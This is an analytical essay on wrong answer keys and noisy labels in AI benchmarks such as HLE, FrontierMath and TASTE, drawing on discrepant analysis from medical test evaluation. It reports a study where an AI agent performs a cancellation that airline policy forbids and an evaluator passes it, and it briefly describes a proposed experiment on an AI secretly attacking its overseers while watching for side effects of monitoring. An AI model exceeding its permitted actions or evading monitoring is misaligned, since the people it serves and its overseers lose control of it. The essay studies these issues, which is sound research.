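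| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
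| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The revision left the models' ranking unchanged, except that it broke the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Scores rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and most of the original gaps between neighbouring models were larger than the differences in their gains. Gaps of a point or less mean little here. The gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to 0.7 points, and two models have identical original scores on both sets of questions, which may be a copying error. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as the other models, so there is no sign that its maker's part in the revision helped it.

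The last two columns show that the changed questions, once corrected, are easier than the unchanged ones for every model, and much easier for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 scores 43% on them and about 24% on the rest. HLE's difficulty filter would produce this pattern, because a sound question had to be hard to get in, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that most of the uncertain questions are among the unchanged ones, and some of their keys must be wrong, which lowers the scores in the last column. If half of the uncertain keys were wrong, GPT-5.2 would score about 49% on the sound unchanged questions, close to its 52.5% on the corrected ones. Grok's gap would shrink less, from 19 points to about 14.

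The other explanation is that models influenced the corrections. One model was given earlier models' responses to the question and proposed repairs, and the experts who made the final choice could see such proposals. If the new keys are biased towards the answers that models tend to give, scores on the changed questions will be too high. Having experts solve a sample of these questions without seeing any model's work could show how large this effect is.

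The models' stated confidence also fits the idea that many of the old keys were wrong. On HLE, each model states its confidence in its answer, and *calibration error* measures how far this confidence is from the model's actual success rate. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. Much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty keys and questions.

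Confidence was less useful for spotting badly worded questions. When the reviewers fixed the faulty wording, each model's average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to flag such questions, but a shift this small would be hard to see on a single question, especially in an exam where many sound questions are difficult enough to make a model unsure.

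### FrontierMath: from one error in twenty to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The paper that introduced it, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

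The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts. Tiers 1–3 are the base set, and Tier 4 is a later addition of 50 exceptionally difficult problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

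Errors were no more common in the hardest problems, but they were much harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. The counts combine wrong keys with badly stated problems and grading faults, so the 42% is an upper limit on the share of wrong keys.

Chance can't explain the jump from 5% to 42% unless the early subsample was tiny. Epoch AI added problems to the benchmark after the first announcement, but Tier 4 accounts for only 19 of the 147 faulty problems. If the original problems had errors at close to the later rate, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of those errors.

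That is less surprising than it sounds, because a reviewer has to solve the problem to be sure of the answer key, and here that can take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution and finds each step plausible can easily miss a slip that changes the final number. Besiroglu and colleagues did not consider the 5% satisfactory and planned more expert reviews and larger rewards for error reports. However, they compared it with the error rates of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, although it measured only the errors a second reading could find.

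In 2024, low scores did not help find wrong reference answers in FrontierMath. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so flagging every failure would have flagged nearly the whole benchmark. By the time Gemini 3 Pro could solve 38% of Tiers 1–3, a failure had begun to give some evidence that the reference answer was wrong.

A few errors were found one at a time. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 that had affected scores. One fault was in the grader, and fixing it gave five versions of OpenAI's models credit for answers they had already given. The other problem was badly stated, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. They were also among the five that gained from the grading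 fix, so after the repairs each had both problems right, which together are worth about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem test.

Epoch AI also corrected one of its public problems. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as stated, but the problem's author had meant to ask something else. Agreement on a twelve-digit number is much stronger evidence of a wrong reference answer than agreement on a multiple-choice exam, because models are very unlikely to reach the same number unless they have done the same calculation. They could still have made the same mistake in setting up the calculation, so someone has to check the mathematics.

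On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The new version followed a month later.

The May flags covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 147. Even if every May flag was right, the flags caught at most about 80% of the faulty problems and missed at least 30. If some were false alarms, they caught fewer. Human reviewers or further AI checks after 11 May may have found the extra problems, or the final count may include lesser errors as well as fatal ones. Epoch AI's changelog gives only totals, so it doesn't show who confirmed each error, how many of the first flags were wrong, or how the later errors were found. The May flags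 therefore have no published precision, only Epoch AI's judgement that most were valid.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. If its models were trained on the reference answers, they could repeat some wrong ones and be marked correct, so a search among their failures would miss those errors. A review that works through the problems doesn't have this weakness, provided the reviewing model hasn't seen the solutions.

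*The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter of 12 June, reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Some of any increase over older scores must come from the repairs. If none of the faulty problems gave credit for a correct answer, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3, and Gemini 3 Pro's 38% would mean that it solved two-thirds of the problems without faults. If the repaired problems are about as hard as the others, the same model would then score around 66% on the new version without being any better at mathematics. The real effect is probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed the answer.

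## When the reference is human judgement: research proposals and other contested labels

A FrontierMath answer can be mathematically wrong even if every reviewer approves it. Some benchmarks have no such outside check. Their reference labels record which of two things a person preferred, and a model scores by choosing the same one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. "Taste" here means a sense of which projects are worth doing. The paper estimates that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance.

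If so many strong models failed on an arithmetic or medical benchmark, that would be a reason to recheck the labels. Whether their failure is a reason to recheck the labels here depends on where the labels came from and how far a second opinion can confirm them.

### How a preference became a label

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 real proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had it infer the questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and ended up with 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the model, cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

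One question is how to anticipate attacks by an AI system that secretly works against its overseers. A proposal written in response would test whether such a system attacks more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays, and would list the side effects worth hiding. Someone who runs a research programme has to decide whether this is a better use of four months than the other ideas.

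Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four researchers to a question. The labels came out of four steps:

1. Each researcher read a question's three proposals alone and gave each an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
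2. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and its members could then revise their scores and confidence.
3. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart after the discussion, with strong confidence on both. The proposal with the higher score became the reference label.
4. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs. One had appeared in 40, and the limit cut the benchmark from 166 pairs to 92.

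The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo reading and four for discussion. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answer different questions.

Each label records one person's scores. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels (71%), one scoring 38 and the other 27.

### How often a second researcher agrees

Baig and colleagues checked labels against the scores of the other two researchers on the question, who had not discussed it with the person who gave the label. When the two proposals answered different questions, often nobody else had scored both, so the team picked one of these other researchers at random for each proposal and compared the two scores. The comparison agreed with the label in 77% of 85 pairs. The other seven pairs were tied.

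Comparing scores from different researchers probably makes agreement look a little worse than it is. Suppose a strict researcher would give proposal A a 3 and proposal B a 2, and a lenient one would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A, but B wins 4 to 3 if the strict researcher scores A and the lenient one scores B. Agreement is 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals.

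Agreement was much lower before any filtering. For proposals that answer the same question, the second researchers agreed as follows:

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so these researchers' 53% agreement before the discussion was barely above chance. Agreement reached 68% only after the discussion and only among confident researchers. Discussion alone slightly lowered overall agreement, which is odd if its main effect was to clear up misreadings. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and the increase from 59% among confident researchers could be due to chance.

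Requiring a two-point gap helped more consistently. It raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, though on just 18 comparisons, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. The limit on repeated proposals then brought overall agreement on the benchmark to 77%. That figure depends somewhat on which repeated pairs the team dropped, as random choices gave between 70% and 82%.

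The 77% figure may be too high because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same judgements they used to build the benchmark, and the subset that looks best in one set of data usually looks less good in the next. For example, on same-question pairs, the researcher who supplied 38 of the labels agreed with the second researchers 59% of the time before the discussion and, for strong-confidence judgements, 62% of the time after it. Neither figure was filtered for the score gap. A new group of researchers judging the same 92 pairs would give a cleaner estimate.

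Unfiltered judgements would have been misleading, because they can look like a finding. In a separate round, researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussing them or rating their own confidence. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so this apparent tie could have occurred however good or bad the proposals were.

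### The highest score a perfect judge could get

If researchers disagree with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, no model should be expected to score 100%. A short calculation shows what it could score. Suppose that for every pair, most researchers in the field would prefer one of the two proposals. Let p be the chance that the label matches this majority preference, and suppose that a second researcher matches it with the same chance, independently. The two agree when both match it or both miss it:

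agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 77%, this is (1 + √0.54) / 2, or about 87%. A judge that always chose the majority's favourite would therefore match about 87% of the labels. The other agreement figures give different ceilings:

| Judgements | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, unfiltered | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
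| The benchmark | 77% | 87% |
| The 50 pairs with a single second scorer | 83% | 91% |

The formula treats all pairs as equally clear, which they surely aren't. At the other extreme, researchers might be unanimous on 54% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 77%. A perfect judge would also score only 77%, because an evenly split pair has no majority to find. Any mixture of these two extremes gives a ceiling from 77% to 87%.

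The labels could also match the majority more often than estimated, because the formula assumes that they are no more reliable than the second opinions. The labels come from researchers with strong confidence, while the second researchers could have any level of confidence. If the second researchers matched the majority only 80% of the time, the labels would have to match it 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement.

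Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because all ten researchers came from the MATS fellowship or the Constellation research centre. If people there share a preference for certain kinds of project, they will agree with each other more often than with the rest of the field. With only 85 pairs, the 77% also has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which alone means the 87% could be anywhere from 80% to 92%. The repeated proposals widen that range further.

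Even so, noisy labels explain little of the models' poor results. If a label matches the majority preference with probability p and a model matches it with probability q, the model's expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p at 87%, Fable 5's score of 60% implies a q of about 64%, so label noise lowered its score by about four points. A model that scores 50% would also have scored 50% with perfect labels.

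However, if the filters did not work and real agreement on the 92 pairs were no higher than the original 53%, a perfect judge would score only 62%, and Fable 5's score would be close to that. The conclusion that models judge proposals badly therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that filtering raised agreement.

### Nineteen models and a coin

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60% on the 92 pairs, with an average of 52%. If 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the highest score would on average be about 60% and the lowest about 40%. The spread of the models' scores is therefore about what we would expect if none of them could predict the labels at all.

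The order of the models therefore means very little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was not just luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. When it scored the proposals one at a time, its score again rose with more reasoning, from 46% to 58%. Both tests used the same 92 pairs, so the second only partly confirms the first.

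Newer models did no better than older ones. The seven released in July 2026 averaged 52%, the same as the other twelve.

The prompt also affects the scores. In the main test, each model had to predict the scores of one researcher, about whom it knew almost nothing. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, but Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% when it also saw how the researchers had judged other proposals. The margin of error on 92 pairs is too large for these changes to show which set-up is best, but 60% is clearly not a firm limit on what models of mid-2026 could do.

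The comparison with people is also not quite even. The second researchers discussed the proposals with each other before settling on their scores, so the 77% describes people who had talked to a colleague, while each model worked alone. On the 52 pairs that remain without the four most frequent proposals, researchers agreed with the labels 70% of the time and Fable 5 matched 62%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

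The way the proposals were selected may have made the task harder for models in particular. Opus 4.6 generated the ideas four at a time and kept the one it rated highest from each batch, so researchers never saw most of the ideas that a model could easily recognise as weak. HLE's difficulty filter had a similar effect. Models might do better at sorting unselected proposals, which is closer to how a laboratory would use the models.

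### What a score below chance means

A judge with no idea which proposal the researchers preferred will score around 50%. Noise in the labels moves every score towards 50%, but not past it. If a model scores reliably below 50%, its choices carry information about the labels, because reversing them would beat chance. The model is probably following a criterion that the researchers ignored or counted against a proposal.

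On 92 pairs, a single score has to fall below about 40% before chance is unlikely to explain it. None of the 19 models scored that low overall, but the pattern is clear in the 18 pairs where both proposals answer the same question. When the models were given the question, they matched 33% of these labels on average, and 16 of the 19 scored below half. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average rose to 47%.

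Researchers were told to disregard how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did this well enough. The models had the same instructions but didn't follow them consistently. When both proposals in a pair addressed the same question, 42% of the models' reasons were mainly about how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs.

One recorded discussion suggests why rewarding a good fit would produce wrong answers and not just random ones. A researcher marked down a proposal for lack of novelty because it was "just executing the prompt". If researchers often think the proposal that follows the prompt most closely is the least original, a model that rewards following the prompt will get those pairs backwards. This explanation is plausible but not established, since there are only 18 pairs and the models probably share this preference.

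A second experiment also points to a difference in criteria. Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. They correlated these ratings with the models' choices and with the researchers' labels. A correlation of 1 means the two always go together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model's rating | Correlation with the model's own choice | Correlation with the researchers' label |
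|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Feasibility | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, while the researchers tended to choose the one the models rated as more novel. So the models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences, but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. Both groups leaned towards the less feasible project, perhaps because ambitious ideas are harder to carry out.

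If the novelty ratings are roughly normally distributed, correlations of this size mean that picking the more novel proposal would match about 65% to 72% of the labels, which is higher than every score in the main test. This rule would need testing on new pairs, since it comes from looking at these labels. Even a good result there wouldn't show that novelty is the right thing to reward. Someone who thinks a safety project should above all matter for safety could side with the models based on the same table.

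### Which disagreements are errors

The audits of other benchmarks treated models' disagreement with a label as a sign that the label was wrong. TASTE's results allow a similar test, with the second researchers as the panel. On 79 pairs, a majority of the second researchers' comparisons favoured one side. That majority supported the label on 63 pairs and opposed it on 16, or 20%.

On these research proposals, disagreement by one of the two best models is almost no help in predicting whether other researchers would reject the label. Judging by its scores on the two groups, Fable 5 disagreed with about 30 of the 79 labels. The second researchers had opposed about 7 of those 30, or 23%, hardly more than the 20% expected from random picks. For Kimi K3, it was about 7 of 34, or 21%. In TACRED, by contrast, annotators changed half of the labels that most models contradicted and only 9% of the controls.

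For each of the 16 opposed labels, two researchers preferred one proposal and a third, at least as confident, preferred the other. Even these are not label errors in the usual sense. The third researcher may have noticed something the other two missed, as lone members of the ImageNet and HLE panels sometimes did, but there may be no decisive evidence for either choice.

Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements between researchers in the recorded discussions and sorted them by main cause. The last column of the table below adds what it would take to resolve each kind.

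| Cause of the disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Finding that work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewriting the proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposals answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Doing the research |
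| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | No further evidence |
| Other | 19% | – |

The first two causes are plain mistakes, and together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. A label based on such a mistake is wrong, because the researcher would withdraw it on seeing the passage or the paper. The next two causes make an item ambiguous, and better wording would help.

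Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to classify. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, one of them will turn out to be wrong, but nobody knows which when they assign the label. Researchers can also disagree because they weigh a proposal's qualities differently, even when both have every fact right. In one exchange, a researcher preferred a simple first experiment while her partner wanted something more original, and they agreed to differ after hearing each other's reasons. A review panel could choose between them, but it would only be adding its own preference.

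A model did the sorting, so the percentages are rough, but going by them, careful review could remove perhaps a quarter of the disagreements and better wording another tenth. For much of the rest, a single reference label is misleading because it records a split opinion as settled. A benchmark could instead store how many researchers preferred each proposal and score models on how well they predict the split. TASTE's models already give probabilities, but the scoring counts only which side of 50% they fall on. Four opinions per proposal would be too few to measure the split well.

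### Judging by results instead

Carrying out the projects could in principle resolve the disagreements about expectations. For the 50 proposals in TASTE, that would take 50 teams four months each and cost about $3 million in computing, at the fellowship's budget of $15,000 a month. People would then have to judge how much the results mattered.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids preferences by testing a narrower skill. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a research problem. The model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the model needs to match an expert's score, and a model that needs half as much counts as having twice the taste. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by at least two human experts, out of 24 in all.

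On this measure, the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the experts, with a ratio of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. Opus 5.5 was not among the 19 models in TASTE, but it seems unlikely that models this good at choosing experiments have no sense of what makes a research plan promising. This is some reason to think the near-chance scores on TASTE reflect a difference in what models and researchers value, but a weak one, because TasteVal supplies the problem, and choosing a problem is a large part of what TASTE's researchers were judging.

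In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote over 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using only literature available in 2025. The score depends on how closely the proposals match the work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Publications reflect months of effort by many people, so they are better evidence of a field's preferences than one reader's score after ten minutes. But they are still evidence of preferences rather than quality, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss, and a fashionable one that led nowhere can count as a match.

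## What is missed when only disputed items are checked again

Most of the audits above had people recheck only the items where models disagreed with the reference label. Medical laboratories took the same shortcut, called *discrepant analysis*, when they evaluated new tests for infections. Statisticians argued about it throughout the late 1990s.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The older way to detect the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* was to grow it from a patient's sample in cell culture. Newer tests amplify the bacterium's genetic material and can find infections that culture misses. A laboratory that treats culture results as correct will count those infections as false alarms. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but, because the standard is faulty, appears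 to detect only 67.1%.

Discrepant analysis tries to repair this in three steps:

1. Run the new test and the old standard on every sample.
2. Where they disagree, run a third test, the *resolver*.
3. Replace the old standard's result with the resolver's wherever those two differ, and work out the new test's accuracy again.

In a benchmark, the model corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the old standard, and the panel to the resolver.

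Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates are too high, even with a perfect resolver. If the new test and the old standard make the same mistake on a sample, they agree, so the resolver never checks the sample and the mistake counts as a correct result.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US regulator of medical devices, has an example with 220 patients whose true condition is known:

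| New test and old standard | Patients | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 211 | 204 | 7 |
| Disagree | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The new test agrees with the old standard on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. When a perfect resolver settles the nine disagreements, the figure rises to 219, or 99.5%. The new test is actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, so rechecking only the disagreements turns an estimate that was half a point too low into one that is three points too high.

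The practice also had defenders. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* concluded that, in the chlamydia case, discrepant analysis gives only a small bias in specificity (the share of uninfected people whom the test clears), generally less than comparison with culture alone. But its estimates of sensitivity (the share of infected people whom the test detects) depend heavily on whether culture ever gives a false positive. Hawkins and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that the resolved figures are always higher than the raw ones but that either can be closer to the truth.

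Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared several methods by calculation. In one setting with independent errors, discrepant analysis overstated a test's sensitivity by 2 to 5 points. Using the imperfect standard alone understated sensitivity by much more, and discrepant analysis came closest to the truth overall. They add that overestimates do more harm in medicine than underestimates, so other fields might tolerate the method. That is a weak justification for using it on benchmarks whose scores help people decide whether a model is fit for use.

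The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the cases where it disagrees with the old standard. It wants at least some of the agreeing cases rechecked too. If the recheck is accurate, the disagreements can show whether the new test or the old standard is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on imperfect standards, likewise describes discrepant analysis, in which only the disagreements are rechecked, as typically not recommended.

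### The same bias in a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two options each, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and a model's true accuracy is 90%. The model repeats about 5 of the 50 wrong answers if its errors are independent of the key's, but it might repeat 25 if it and the people who wrote the key learned from similar sources.

| | Independent errors | 25 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
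| Key right, model right | 855 | 875 |
| Key right, model wrong | 95 | 75 |
| Key wrong, model right | 45 | 25 |
| Key wrong, model repeats the error | 5 | 25 |
| Score on the original key | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Score after a perfect panel settles every disagreement | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the errors are independent, the original score is four points too low, and the panel's corrections make it half a point too high. With 25 shared errors, the original score happens to be correct, and the corrections make it wrong by 2.5 points even though the panel makes no mistakes.

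Let A be the model's true accuracy, e the share of items with a wrong key, and s the share of items on which the model repeats the key's error. With two options:

original score = A − e + 2s

resolved score = A + s

When the key is wrong, the model loses a point for a right answer and gains an undeserved one for repeating the key's error. The panel reviews only disagreements, so it restores the lost points but leaves the undeserved ones in the score. By these formulas, the original score is a better estimate than the corrected one whenever the model repeats more than a third of the key's errors. In the FDA's example, the old standard was wrong about 15 patients, and the new test repeated 7 of those errors, nearly half.

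This partly explains why the medical dispute lasted. Critics and defenders could both be right, depending on how many errors the two tests shared.

Models do share benchmark labelling errors on this scale. By Guo's figures, a typical ImageNet classifier matches about 47% of the wrong labels, probably because it trained on labels made in the same way. With 11.1% of the labels wrong, checking only that classifier's misses, even perfectly, would overstate its accuracy by about five points, which is a larger error than leaving the labels uncorrected would produce.

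### Why the score can only rise

When a panel reviews only the items a model got wrong, the model's percentage score can rise but not fall. The score stays the same if the panel upholds the reference label or chooses a third answer. It rises if the panel accepts the model's answer, which adds a point, or discards the item, which reduces the number of items counted.

The FDA remarks that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example with independent errors there are 140 disagreements, and different panels would produce these scores:

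| Panel | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Always right | 90.5% |
| Right on 90% of the disputes | 91.0% |
| Flips a coin | 93.0% |
| Always sides with the model | 100% |

The careless panels give the model higher scores than the careful one does. The model is wrong in 95 of the 140 disputes, so a panel's random mistake is more likely to favour the model than to count against it.

The bias matters even more when researchers compare models. Add a second model that is also 90% accurate and errs independently, but whose disagreements nobody checks:

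| | Original key | After checking the first model's disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| First model, independent errors | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Second model | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| First model, 25 shared errors | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Second model | 86.0% | 88.0% |

The second model gains from most of the corrected keys, but loses a point wherever it repeated an error that the panel fixed. The first model loses no points this way, because any error it repeats stays in the key. Two equally good models therefore end up 0.9 points apart in one case and 4.5 in the other. In the second case, the correction slightly widened a gap that was already spurious. The rescoring of word senses on lexEN showed a milder version of this effect, since GPT-5.5, which supplied the flags, lost credit on fewer items than Claude Fable 5.

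Uncorrected keys don't always distort comparisons much. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated pairs of medical tests judged against an imperfect standard. The difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the standard's and the other's didn't. Odds ratios were less reliable and were wrong even when the errors were independent.

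If two models are truly 90% and 95% accurate, they score 86.0% and 90.5% on the faulty key, so the gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5. But the better model's odds of a correct answer are truly 2.1 times as high as the other's, and on the faulty key they appear only 1.55 times as high. Similarly, the better model truly halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%, but the measured rate falls only from 14% to 9.5%.

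### How often models make the same mistakes

Checking only disputed items cannot measure how often a model repeats the key's errors, because the model and the key agree on those items. Studies of how often models repeat each other's errors provide indirect evidence. In both the image-question and fact-checking studies described earlier, models that got the same item wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

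Adding more models finds fewer new errors than it would if the models' mistakes were independent. A model acting as the panel may also approve the errors it was meant to catch.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change an airline's or a shop's database. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and an automated evaluator reads the transcript and passes it.

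Two people labelled 120 conversations by criteria independent of any evaluator's output and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The automated evaluator passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger model still passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one took place, but it had an unfair advantage because it used the benchmark's own record of what the task called for. When Im gave the strongest evaluator the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

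The main evaluator repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time on a second run, but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Running the same model again is therefore a weak check on its verdicts. However, eleven conversations is a small sample, and the study cannot show whether the agent and the evaluator shared a misjudgement or a smooth transcript misled the evaluator.

Access to outside evidence may help, as it seems to have in the cybersecurity audit, where GPT-5.4 searched official sources and upheld most of the disputed answer keys.

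### Whether reviewers drift towards the model's answer

Reviewers may also be swayed by a fluent argument. This could be tested by showing the model's answer to randomly chosen reviewers and hiding it from the others. None of the audits above reports such a test, so the evidence is circumstantial.

ImageNet's crowd workers tended to approve the model's suggestion even when neither option was right, and the annotators in the GPT-4o case study often adopted the model's answer. But the crowd workers may have been hasty rather than persuaded, and the annotators may have learned something from it.

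Even modest drift would inflate the model's score and make the benchmark look worse than it is. Suppose the panel in the example accepts all 45 of the model's correct answers and also 20% of its 95 wrong ones. The model's score rises to 92.4% instead of 90.5%, and the audit reports 64 wrong keys where a perfect panel would have found 45.

Blind review prevents this, but the reviewers have to work out each answer themselves, which can take days on a FrontierMath problem. They also miss useful leads from the model's output, such as an obscure paper they hadn't heard of.

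An option that takes less work is to have reviewers write down their own answer, then read the model's argument and answer again. Publishing both answers would show how many reviewers changed their minds. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro came close to this, but the engineers' recorded labels date from after they had seen the model's argument. Researchers could also include some persuasive wrong answers on items whose keys are beyond doubt. The share that reviewers accept would directly measure how often a persuasive argument misleads them.

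A blinded judgement is independent but can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes independence from accuracy. A specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray gives an independent opinion, but such scans detect only 89–91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

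### Checking some of the undisputed items

The most direct remedy is to send the panel a random sample of items on which the model and the key agree. These are the control items described at the start. The TACRED audit is one of the few in which people checked any.

A control sample of undisputed items has to be large to detect rare errors. In the example with independent errors, only 5 of the 860 undisputed keys are wrong. A sample of 100 would miss all of them more than half the time, and finding no errors in 100 still allows an error rate of up to about 3%, or 26 items. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free controls, over twice the number of disputed items. Heavily shared errors are easier to detect. With 25 wrong keys among 900 undisputed items, a sample of 100 would miss them all only about 6% of the time.

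Once the panel has checked both kinds of item, each result has to count in proportion to the number of items it represents. Hawkins and colleagues show how with invented figures for 3,000 specimens. A perfect resolver checks 200 from each group:

| New test | Old standard | Specimens | Diseased among the 200 checked | Estimated diseased in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
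| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detects an estimated 1,950 (1,710 + 240) of the 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. The raw comparison with the old standard gives 90%. Discrepant analysis, which treats the old standard as correct wherever the two tests agree, would give 98.6%.

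There are 800 disagreements here, so rechecking only the disputed items takes 800 resolver tests. The weighted estimate uses the same number. Ignoring the old standard and running the resolver on a random sample would take about 1,450 tests to match the weighted estimate's precision.

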